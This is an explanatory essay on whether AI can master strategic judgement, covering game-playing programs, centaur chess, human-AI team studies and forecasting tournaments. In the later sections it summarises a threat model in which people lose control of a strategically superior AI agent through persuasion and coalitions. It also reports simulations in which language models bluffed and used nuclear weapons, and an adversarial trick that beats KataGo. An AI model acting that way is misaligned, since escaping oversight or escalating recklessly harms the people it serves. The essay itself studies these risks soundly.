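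Even if the twelvefold figure were accurate, it would not show that acceleration sustains itself. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, that happens only if each extra point on the Epoch index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. A twelvefold gain meets that standard only if it comes from a rise of about 18 points or fewer. Claude Opus 4.8 was already 16 points above the model they started from, and Anthropic has since trained several stronger ones.

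### Tidy tests and messy work

All of these measurements favour tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result. Naam argues that this makes the best-known charts badly misleading about real work. He compared horizons inferred from the Epoch index with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' use of AI. At 80 per cent success, he found real horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the agents' favour for unclear or impossible assignments.

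Part of the gap comes from the way METR times its tasks. If an expert in a field works ten times as fast as the general programmers METR timed, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. Steady growth would also close a 33-fold gap after about five doublings, which take 20 months at the fast pace and 35 at the slow one. Naam's stronger point is that the gap has been widening. OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If AI performance improves more slowly on real work than on the tests, the error in a forecast based on the tests grows every year, and adding a fixed delay to the forecast will not correct it.

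The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models are unreliable on problems unlike those they were trained on. He thinks success on a selection of software tasks is weak evidence about tasks in general. He is right that METR's trend comes mostly from software, and nobody has shown that other abilities are improving at the same rate. His objection is weaker against the argument for an intelligence explosion, which depends only on the narrow abilities needed to improve AI.

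Optimists have a harder case to make about strategic judgement, because a computer can't check it the way it checks a program. Choosing research directions and planning are the closest to strategy of the tasks OpenAI measures, but researchers seldom delegate them to agents, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well agents would do.

Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, has a more basic objection, which is that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text. He thinks a machine needs an internal model of the world so that it can predict the effects of its actions and plan by comparing those predictions. Strategy relies on this ability, which Vinge described as running "what if's" in one's head.

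Longer time horizons are some evidence against LeCun, since an agent can't finish a 16-hour programming task without some ability to plan. But an agent can run its program to see what happens, which lets it replace much of the prediction with trial and error, while a general can't practice an invasion repeatedly against the real enemy. LeCun could also be right about language models and still wrong about the date, because a language model that is good enough at AI research might help people find the better design he has in mind.

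## Strategy games and what became of human-machine teams

Games are the clearest case of machines surpassing people at something like strategy. Players choose a course of action against an opponent who responds, and in some games they also bluff, hide their forces or form alliances. Chess has the longest record of what happens to people who work alongside increasingly strong machines.

### Search in Deep Blue

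When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, by 3½ points to 2½, it relied mainly on search. A search program tries each legal move, each reply, and each answer to that reply, continuing to a chosen depth. It then scores the final positions and works backwards, assuming that both sides choose their best moves. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking twelve moves ahead, six by each player, means following about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ sequences. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second (Schaeffer, 2001, *A Gamut of Games*), and at that speed following them all would take more than 500 years.

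Alpha-beta search avoids most of this work. It stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already examined. If the program happens to try the best moves first, only a few billion positions remain, which Deep Blue could search in about 20 seconds.

The scores came from a human-written formula that added up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Kasparov examined about two positions a second and Deep Blue about a hundred million times as many, so his better judgement nearly made up for the difference in speed. Deep Blue's victory showed that enough search could beat better judgement, at least in a game where people could write down a good formula.

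### Learned evaluation in AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Nobody had written such a formula for Go, which also has far more legal moves than chess. DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks instead. A policy network suggested promising moves, and a value network estimated who would win from a given position. The networks learned first from human experts' games and then from games AlphaGo played against itself. AlphaGo won all five games against the European champion, the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported that people had thought this at least a decade away. Two months after the paper was published, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

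AlphaZero dispensed with the human games. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain, it started with random play and the rules. For a position s, a single network produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result. The program then simulates 800 continuations, concentrating on moves that look good or that it has rarely tried, and obtains improved move probabilities π. It plays a whole game against itself in this way and records the result z as 1, 0 or −1. Training adjusts the network to reduce

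(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The first term makes the network better at predicting who will win. The second makes its first guess about a move more like the conclusion it reached after searching, so the next search starts from better guesses.

AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess in nine hours. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. That score corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points, roughly what Stockfish gains when its efficiency doubles, so AlphaZero's method was more remarkable than its margin of victory. Stockfish also played with little memory and a fixed one minute per move, which critics considered a handicap.

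AlphaZero's training also shows that late feedback does not by itself prevent a machine from learning strategy. The program received no score for individual moves, only the result at the end of each game. It could learn which moves mattered because it had the results of millions of games to compare.

DeepMind used the same AlphaZero design for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero was therefore a general method for training specialists, and it fell short of producing a general strategist.

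### Hidden information, real time and negotiation

Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so the methods that work in chess fail. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100, holding either an unbeatable hand or nothing. The opponent must risk $100 to win $200, so calling breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. If the player bluffs more often than that, the opponent should always call, and if the player bluffs less often, the opponent should always fold. The right way to play a weak hand therefore depends on how the player would have played a strong one, and a program cannot work this out by searching forward from the actual cards.

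*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus coped with this in the two-player game. Libratus first solved a simplified version of poker to get a "blueprint" for the whole game. In the later stages of a hand, it calculated a finer strategy for that part and kept it consistent with the blueprint, so that opponents could not profit by steering play there. A third component added to the blueprint overnight to cover bets that opponents had used to probe for gaps. In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals over three weeks. The Gradient's *Libratus* reports that it won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.

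In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, there is a strategy that cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. With three or more players, that guarantee disappears. Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, nevertheless beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. It looked only a short way ahead and assumed that each opponent might switch between several styles of play after that point. Training it cost about $150 in rented computing. The result is encouraging for the prospect of machine strategists, since few real contests have only two sides, but the evidence comes from games played, without a theoretical guarantee.

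DeepMind's AlphaStar, also from 2019, played StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. Ordinary self-play tends to cycle through strategies in this game, because a program that learns to beat its current opponent can lose the ability to beat earlier ones. DeepMind first trained programs on recordings of human games, then set up a league in which some programs were trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. With limits on how fast it could act, AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players, though the very best may still have been stronger.

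Meta's Cicero (2022) had to negotiate in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players bargain in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Promises are not binding. Cicero used the board and the other players' messages to predict their moves, chose its own moves, and then used a language model to write messages consistent with that plan. Self-play alone would not have worked, because programs that practise only with each other learn to play in ways that human allies neither expect nor understand, so Meta's researchers kept Cicero's planning close to the way people play. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game.

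Cicero won at Diplomacy mostly through tactics. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), by Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues, reports two dozen further games in which Cicero consistently outplayed people but was poor at deceiving and persuading them.

### What games supply

These games supply three things that most real strategy lacks:

- *Fixed rules.* Players know every legal move in advance, so a program can simulate what may follow. A rival company can do something that nobody had on the list.
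- *A clear score.* Everyone agrees who won. Historians still argue about whether some wars achieved anything.
- *Millions of cheap repetitions.* If each of AlphaZero's training games had taken a year, even a thousand played side by side would have needed 44,000 years.

Cicero relaxed only the last of these, and only partly. Its developers could easily simulate moves but not conversations with people, so the language model had to learn from about 40,000 recorded games that included messages. The rules and scoring stayed fixed, and a player still won by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres. Cicero's opponents could say anything they liked, which was new, but their words could affect the result only by influencing which orders players chose from a short list of legal ones.

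A later DeepMind program, MuZero, reduced the need for fixed rules in another way, by learning its own model of how a game works. But it still learned from a simulator that applied the rules correctly every time, and nobody has such a simulator for a price war.

### Freestyle chess

In 1998 Kasparov helped organise a contest between human-computer teams in León, Spain, the kind of contest Vinge had wanted. Between 2005 and 2008 a sponsor in Abu Dhabi paid for eight large online tournaments in "freestyle" chess, in which players could use any help they wanted. People called the teams centaurs.

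Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first of these tournaments, ahead of grandmasters who also used chess programs. Kasparov wrote afterwards that even Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a laptop. He concluded that a good method of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of the player or the machine.

Tournament victories are a small sample, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the quality of the moves. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013, to check 850 freestyle performances and about as many by programs playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams chose Stockfish's preferred move more often, and had 85 of the 100 best performances on that measure, but their average error was slightly larger than that of the programs.

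The second result makes the first less impressive. A team that runs several programs and plays the move most of them choose will often match another program's choice, even if the person adds no chess insight. The programs with the smallest errors also had more time than the freestyle teams. Regan's comparison suggests that centaurs were about as good as the best programs of 2005 to 2008, but doesn't clearly show that they were better.

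In *Average Is Over* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model for work alongside intelligent machines. *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, explains that the human partner's job was to decide which program to trust when programs disagreed, and seldom to supply chess judgement. For years engines had been too strong for this to help. Choosing between programs has since become useful again, because the leading ones now work on different principles, but a program does the choosing. Researchers combined up to ten versions of AlphaZero, each trained for a different style, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

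People kept a role longest in correspondence chess, where players have days to consider each move. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* describes players and engines researching openings together. It is hard to tell whether this still wins games, because nearly every top-level game now ends in a draw.

### Why the human partner stopped helping

A simple calculation shows how a person can go from an asset to a burden without getting any worse at chess. Let e be the share of positions in which the program chooses a bad move. Suppose the human partner corrects a fraction d of those bad moves but also overrules a fraction f of the good ones, replacing them with mistakes. The team's error rate is then

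e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f,

and the human helps only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f.

A human partner who catches half of a program's errors but spoils one in fifty of its good moves helps only if the program errs often enough. If the program errs in 10 per cent of positions, the partner removes 5 percentage points of error and adds 1.8, which lowers the error rate to 6.8 per cent. If a newer program errs in 1 per cent, the same partner removes half a point and adds nearly two, which raises the rate to about 2.5 per cent. In practice the partner would also catch a smaller share of the newer program's errors, since a stronger program's remaining mistakes are harder for a person to see.

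The human partner could limit the damage by overruling the program less often. But if the partner approves every move, the team plays exactly as well as the program alone, and the human is no longer needed.

### Human-AI teams in experiments

Experiments outside chess show the same dependence on who is stronger. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread within a group. Teams did much better than people alone, with a g of +0.64. But against whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, they did worse:

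| Experiments | Team against the better of person or AI alone (g) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

A g of −0.23 means the average team performed at about the 41st percentile of the better solo performer's results. The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance because it comes from only 34 results, though the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant.

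In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time in each of two tasks, which makes the results easy to compare. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and teams 90. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and teams 69, four points below the AI. By the formula above, people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors in the bird task and changed at least 5 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones in the review task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the machine.

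The experiments tested only a narrow kind of partnership. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, and only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task from the start. The comparison is also demanding, because each team is measured against whichever of the two did better alone. That is known only after the results are in, whereas a manager choosing between a person and a machine often has to guess which will do better.

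*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that most gave participants little chance to learn. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Where participants got AI explanations as well as feedback, teams had a g of +0.30. Where they got explanations without feedback, g was −0.31. No study had deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the experiments may explain the gap.

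Lack of practice cannot explain why chess programs outgrew their human partners, though. Freestyle players learned the result of every game, could replay any position, and cared enough to spend years on the game. They had nearly everything that Berger and colleagues recommend.

A newer meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, such as chatbots based on language models. AI agents found and read the studies, and by 26 October they had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The interval for that estimate, −0.52 to −0.18, overlaps widely with the one from the earlier meta-analysis, so these figures don't establish that teams have got worse as AI has improved. Teams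 did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

The agents may have misread some papers, since Vaccaro and colleagues checked by hand only 30 papers at each stage. Because they required peer review, many of the experiments also used models well behind those of late 2026.

### From partner to overseer to spectator

Many people expect other work to follow the same course as chess, where the human advantage first shrank to overseeing the machine and then disappeared. People played better than programs until the 1990s, then chose between programs' suggestions, and then lost that job to a program too. The experiments make the first stage plausible in other work. If teams gain when the person is stronger and lose when the AI is stronger, then as AI improves, teams should start to lose on one task after another. This is an inference from comparing different tasks, and nobody has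 yet followed a single profession through the whole sequence that chess players went through.

The final stage is harder to extend beyond chess, partly because a freestyle player's only duty was to catch bad moves. The aim of the game was fixed, so chess provides no evidence about whether machines will take over deciding what to aim for. Oversight can also serve purposes other than better performance. A hospital may need a doctor to be accountable even if the doctor's involvement makes the diagnosis slightly less accurate.

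Chess players could also find out when the human had started to make the team weaker. Measuring a success rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 independent trials, and a pair of programs can play that many games in a weekend. A board of directors may make only a few dozen comparable decisions in a decade. It could spend years with a human overseer who makes its decisions worse, or dismiss one who improves them, without enough data to tell.

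A human overseer can still help a Go program that is far stronger than any professional. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one such program, using a trick that another program had found by training specifically to beat it. The trick is to slowly surround a ring of KataGo's stones. KataGo overlooks the threat until it is too late, but a competent human player would notice it. KataGo's developers then trained it against the trick, but researchers found new versions that still worked. A human partner would almost never improve KataGo's moves in an ordinary game, but could have prevented these losses.

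## Whether strategic judgement outside games resists automation

Many people expect strategic judgement to be among the last abilities that machines acquire, partly because nobody can play against a chief executive or a general repeatedly to find their weaknesses, as researchers did with KataGo. But strategy involves more than one ability. A company considering a chip factory has to predict demand, choose whether to build, and decide who has the authority to commit the money. A machine might predict demand better than any manager and still choose badly, and a board might refuse to let it decide even if it chose well. The best studies of machine strategists so far measure only prediction.

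### Why strategy might come late

Companies rarely make decisions as big as building a chip factory, the results come late, and rivals adapt, so a lesson from one decision may not hold for the next. Some of the most useful facts are private, such as how much cash a rival has left or which of a company's own managers are exaggerating. The people in charge may also disagree about what they want. If the founder wants market share and the shareholders want profit, there is no single score that a program could learn to raise.

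Some scholars of business strategy go further. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) summarises their view that an original strategy depends on a new theory of what causes what, and that the data to support such a theory often don't exist yet. On this view, a program that learns from old data could recombine familiar ideas but would miss the turning points that matter most. These scholars also think that experienced managers know a good deal that they have never put into words, and that this knowledge is therefore missing from training data.

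The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, expect intelligence to help less and less as plans get longer. They compare strategy to weather forecasting. A few days ahead, a complex model of the atmosphere easily beats a simple rule. Further ahead, small errors grow until the best forecast is little better than the average for the season. Economies and wars involve many people who react to one another, so Barak and Edelman think forecasts of them have a similar limit, beyond which a cleverer forecaster gains nothing.

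They therefore expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but nobody can assess a ten-year strategy with confidence until a company has followed it. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much advantage over a competitor with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

Long plans are also hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose a program receives a reward only at the end of a plan with H steps, and each step has a probability q of leading to a dead end. It then reaches the reward with probability (1 − q)^H. If q is 1 per cent, this probability is 37 per cent for a plan of 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 for a plan of 1,000. AlphaZero had an easier task because chess allows few moves at each turn and a program can return to an earlier position to try another move.

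Barak and Edelman's other evidence comes from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average. But the people who get these jobs may not be the ones who would do them best. The heads of larger companies also scored higher, from 0.4 at the smallest firms to 0.85 at the largest, which suggests that intelligence matters somewhat.

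The comparison with weather is also incomplete, because a strategist who can't see ten years ahead can still watch what happens and change course. A company that notices falling demand within a week has an advantage over a rival that takes three months, and that advantage doesn't depend on long-range prediction. Chaos limits elaborate plans, but it may make reacting quickly more valuable.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) turned a similar argument into a testable prediction. They think AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple software tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think both tasks contain a lot of "irreducible error", which comes from chance, and people are already close to the limit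 it sets.

A common way of scoring forecasts makes this idea precise. Suppose an event has a true probability p and a forecaster gives it a probability q. If the penalty is the squared difference between q and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Skill can reduce only the part of a forecaster's penalty that comes from misjudging an event's probability. If the true probability is 30 per cent, a perfect forecaster has an average penalty of 0.21, and someone who says 40 per cent averages 0.22. Telling the two apart reliably would take more than 300 independent questions. If good human forecasters are usually this close to the true probability, a machine has little room to improve on them.

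A small difference in forecasting score can still be worth a lot of money. Suppose a betting market puts an event at 40 per cent. Someone who knows that the true figure is 30 can pay 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event doesn't happen. On average the contract pays 70 cents, a profit of about 17 per cent. A company that makes many such bets would care about even a small advantage.

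### What machines have instead of experience

A machine would not have to be very good at strategy to match most people. *Rise of the Strategy Machines*, an older essay in MIT Sloan Management Review, accepted that no machine could yet produce a strategy for a car company, but pointed out that many mergers don't pay off and new products often fail. Language models have also been trained on accounts of far more companies and wars than any executive could live through. They don't get tired, and they answer the same question more consistently than people do.

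Language models' speed may make up for weaker judgement. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, still thinks that the models lack the feel for events that people get from living among them. But he considers this less important than he used to. People often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long, and in half an hour a model can do research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A company could also run hundreds of copies of such a program, each looking for weaknesses in a plan from a different rival's point of view.

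Developers have found a way round the shortage of repetitions, at least for prediction. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that they can give a program only the information available before a past event, have it forecast the result, and then try again with different instructions. A person cannot practise this way on an election whose result they remember. But old records are less useful for learning which action to choose, because they do not show how the alternative would have turned out.

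Simulation can show what would have happened if a decision had been different. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers are using Freeciv, a free computer game about building a civilisation, to test whether AI can predict the effects of decisions. They can load a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Csaszar and colleagues suggest building "market engines" in which programs could practise strategy, as robots practise walking in simulated physics. But a program also learns from the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated rivals never start a price war, the program won't learn that provoking one is dangerous.

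Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told a conference in October 2026 that AI systems would become better strategists if people gave them tasks like running a company, NDTV reported. He also thought superintelligence could be only a year to 18 months away, although he described current abilities as "spiky", with extraordinary results in mathematics but failures of common sense.

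Practice of this kind would work best in small businesses. A thousand AI-run online shops would produce a thousand years of experience in one year, with new sales figures every day. A thousand chip factories would cost trillions of dollars and compete for the same customers, so they would not provide a thousand separate lessons. Turner's suggestion therefore depends on how much running shops would teach a program about running a chip company, which nobody has measured.

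### Strategy as the ability to watch

Most discussions treat strategy as one of the last steps towards general superiority. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay posted on an online forum, proposes watching for strategic ability itself. Its threshold is an AI agent better than the best human groups at strategic action in the real world. Such an agent would need to predict how people behave, persuade them, form coalitions, and carry out plans that last for years.

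The argument is that people could lose control of an AI agent even if it didn't surpass them at everything. An agent that couldn't solve a Rubik's Cube by hand, for example, could pay someone to do it. Turner likewise named persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity as the abilities that would matter most in a system that did not reliably follow human intentions. If this is right, machines could become dangerous strategists while people were still better at other kinds of thinking, so general superiority would be the wrong event to watch for.

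Like Chalmers, the essay's author allows that recursive self-improvement might not produce a superhuman strategist, but thinks this unlikely. The possible obstacle in the essay is that the system would get too little practice with living people.

It would be hard to tell when a machine had crossed this threshold. The definition includes the agent's resources, so the same model might qualify with $10 billion and fail with no money. Including resources makes sense for judging danger, but it means that testing the model alone cannot settle the question. The standard would also rise as people used AI tools to improve their own strategies. Barak and Edelman rely on that improvement when they compare an AI chief executive with a human who has AI advisers. The essay's author doubts that people could stay ahead this way for long, because an AI agent could use most of the same tools.

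### A tournament of thirty ventures

In 1943 Alan Turing told Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that he wanted to build only a "mediocre brain", something like the president of AT&T. It would take in facts about prices and answer "Do I buy or sell?" Csaszar and colleagues open their paper, still a draft in February 2026, with this story and then give today's models a similar test.

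Csaszar and colleagues chose 30 American technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training data ended. Between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the campaigns were still running, 19 language models and two groups of people predicted which projects would raise the most. The models and people all received the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out the projects' names and how much they had raised so far. The researchers put the predictions online before the results came in.

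Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, making 870 comparisons. It had to write an analysis before picking each winner, and each project's number of wins determined its rank. The first human group was 346 managers from the survey platform Prolific, who made three comparisons each for $7.50 and the chance of a small prize. Csaszar and colleagues combined their answers into one ranking. The second group was three investors with MBA training, who ranked all the projects on paper, on camera and without software. Each received $400, and the most accurate received another $400.

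The main score was a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random guesses. The last column below shows how much money an evaluator's top five projects raised, as a share of what the actual top five raised.

| Evaluator | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
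| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The average of the 19 models was 0.51, slightly above the best investor's 0.45. Csaszar and colleagues say in their introduction that the best investor got roughly 60 per cent of pairs right, but the 67 per cent in their results fits a correlation of 0.45 better.

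Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063) and just misses the usual standard of 0.05. Csaszar and colleagues also identified Gemini as the best of 19 models only after seeing the results, which somewhat overstates its performance. In a second set of 26 projects, the models' correlations were slightly lower, and the leading models mostly stayed near the top. No people took part in that round, so it adds no evidence about the gap between people and machines.

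The human opponents were not especially strong. The managers made a few quick judgements about products outside their own business, and the investors were students or recent graduates. Nobody knows who the best judge of new ventures is, so there is no equivalent of Kasparov to test AI against. *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) quotes Csaszar as saying that he and his co-authors do not claim that strategy's "chess moment" has arrived.

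The task may also have been easier than it sounds. Thirteen of the 30 projects offered a physical product and 17 an app, website or other software, and the physical products usually raised more. Someone who picked the physical product whenever a pair contained one of each, and otherwise tossed a coin, would have put about 69 per cent of pairs in the right order, slightly better than the best investor. This rule was chosen with hindsight, but it suggests that much of the models' advantage could come from knowing what crowdfunding backers usually buy. That knowledge is useful to an investor, but foreseeing a rival's next move requires much more.

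The last column depends on even less evidence, because two products, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, brought in 78 per cent of the money that the top five raised. Evaluators who spotted both, such as the managers, did well in this column even if their overall ranking was poor. Investors care about such rare successes, but two cases are too few to show that anyone can find them reliably.

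Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. Csaszar and colleagues call this the "augmentation trap". It fits the experiments in which a person made a stronger machine's decisions worse, although here the researchers merged separate rankings rather than having the person and the machine work together.

The tournament measured prediction over a few weeks. Nobody had to set a price or decide when to launch, and no rival responded to what the evaluators thought. Csaszar and colleagues list competition, longer horizons and outcomes that depend on a company's own execution as the next things to test. The scholars they are responding to expect people to keep their advantage under these conditions.

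### AI against the best forecasters

Forecasting tournaments cover many more kinds of event and have better human opponents. The forecasting site Metaculus ran one between January and April 2026 with 173 AI forecasters, or bots. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, on subjects from elections to Tesla's deliveries. Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of the leading bots with those of the professionals. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.87 to 2.37. They had scored −20.03 in the previous tournament, in the second quarter of 2025.

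Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The bots came close as a team partly because combining their forecasts cancelled some of their errors, since the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals. The bots did better than the professionals on numeric questions and worse on multiple-choice ones, although there were few questions of either kind.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that by July, AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, on a continually updated test called ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had not competed since answering their questions in 2024. The institute therefore had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and the estimate gets less reliable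 every month. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound.

Some ForecastBench questions also come with a betting-market price, which a program can copy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the price it received, after allowing for the number tested. The superforecasters' median hadn't either. A score close to the market's is therefore weak evidence that either group has added information beyond the market price.

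Real bets provide some evidence that AI can find mistakes in market prices. One of Preseen's developers used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. People hear about the winners, though, and a few traders would do extremely well by luck. The developer told Scott Alexander that he could not repeat the result, because his program had already taken most of the easy money. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, reported a more ordinary gain of 6 per cent on $100,000 between June and September.

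AI then beat people in the summer Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. In the spring Cup, people had taken the first two places and an AI had come third. Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A bot won it on 5 September, and other bots came second and fifth.

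Persistence may explain part of this success. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup, and also 33rd of the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Everyone ahead of it had therefore answered more than three-quarters too, which suggests that entrants who skip many questions have little chance of a high place. Bots, unlike people, don't skip questions for lack of time. A company that needs hundreds of forecasts would also value this persistence, but it isn't the same as better judgement on a single question.

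*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions have already failed or soon will. That is premature for their prediction about forecasting, which was that AI would not *meaningfully* outperform trained humans, particularly in teams. AI matching those humans is consistent with this prediction. Alexander thinks the next year or two will show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor's view gains support if AI forecasters level off near the best people, and fails if they go well beyond them.

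Even a much better forecaster would not necessarily be a good strategist. Forecasters in a tournament predict what will happen, but a strategist needs to predict what will happen if, for example, a company builds a factory. About a year before its latest work, the institute found that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI had improved since then but was still worse at these questions than the best superforecasters.

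Causal questions are harder still. Suppose companies usually build factories when demand is already rising. A correct conditional forecast will then associate new factories with high sales, even if the old factories would have supplied most of those sales anyway. To advise a company on whether to build, a program has to separate the effect of building from the reasons for building. Researchers can't score its answer directly, because they can't observe the same company's sales both with and without the new factory.

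Long-range forecasts, like long-range strategies, are hard to test because the results can take 25 years to arrive. AI forecasters also share the human tendency to underestimate AI. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of hard mathematical problems, by the end of the year. Alexander counts this among a long series of underestimates.

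### From predicting to acting

There is less evidence about choosing actions. Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Allen and McDonald in which language models outperformed human decision-makers in business simulations. The simulations involved real strategic choices, but their rules and payoffs were fixed, as in a game. The result shows that a general language model can play such a game well without the millions of practice rounds that AlphaZero needed.

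Persuasion is one part of strategy that machines can practise on real people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The AI had to decide what to say, so this measures its choice of actions, and the donations show that it can change behaviour as well as opinions.

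The result is a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor than the forecasting scores are. They might answer that they were talking about persuading people to act against their own interests, and that a donor may be glad to have given money. The distinction is fair, but it makes their prediction harder to test, because somebody has to decide what a person's interests are. A donation appeal is also much simpler than diplomacy. It ends quickly with a clear result, whereas an alliance can last for years and depends on whether its members keep their promises.

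In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play one another as leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. The models bluffed and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. In nearly every game at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and no model chose to give in or withdraw.

Payne's games show that models can carry out much of the reasoning that strategists use, but not that they do it well. People did not play the same games for comparison, and a model may act more recklessly in a story than it would with real weapons. Whether a model played well also depends on what counts as success, since a leader who keeps a province by using nuclear weapons may win the game and still have made a terrible decision.

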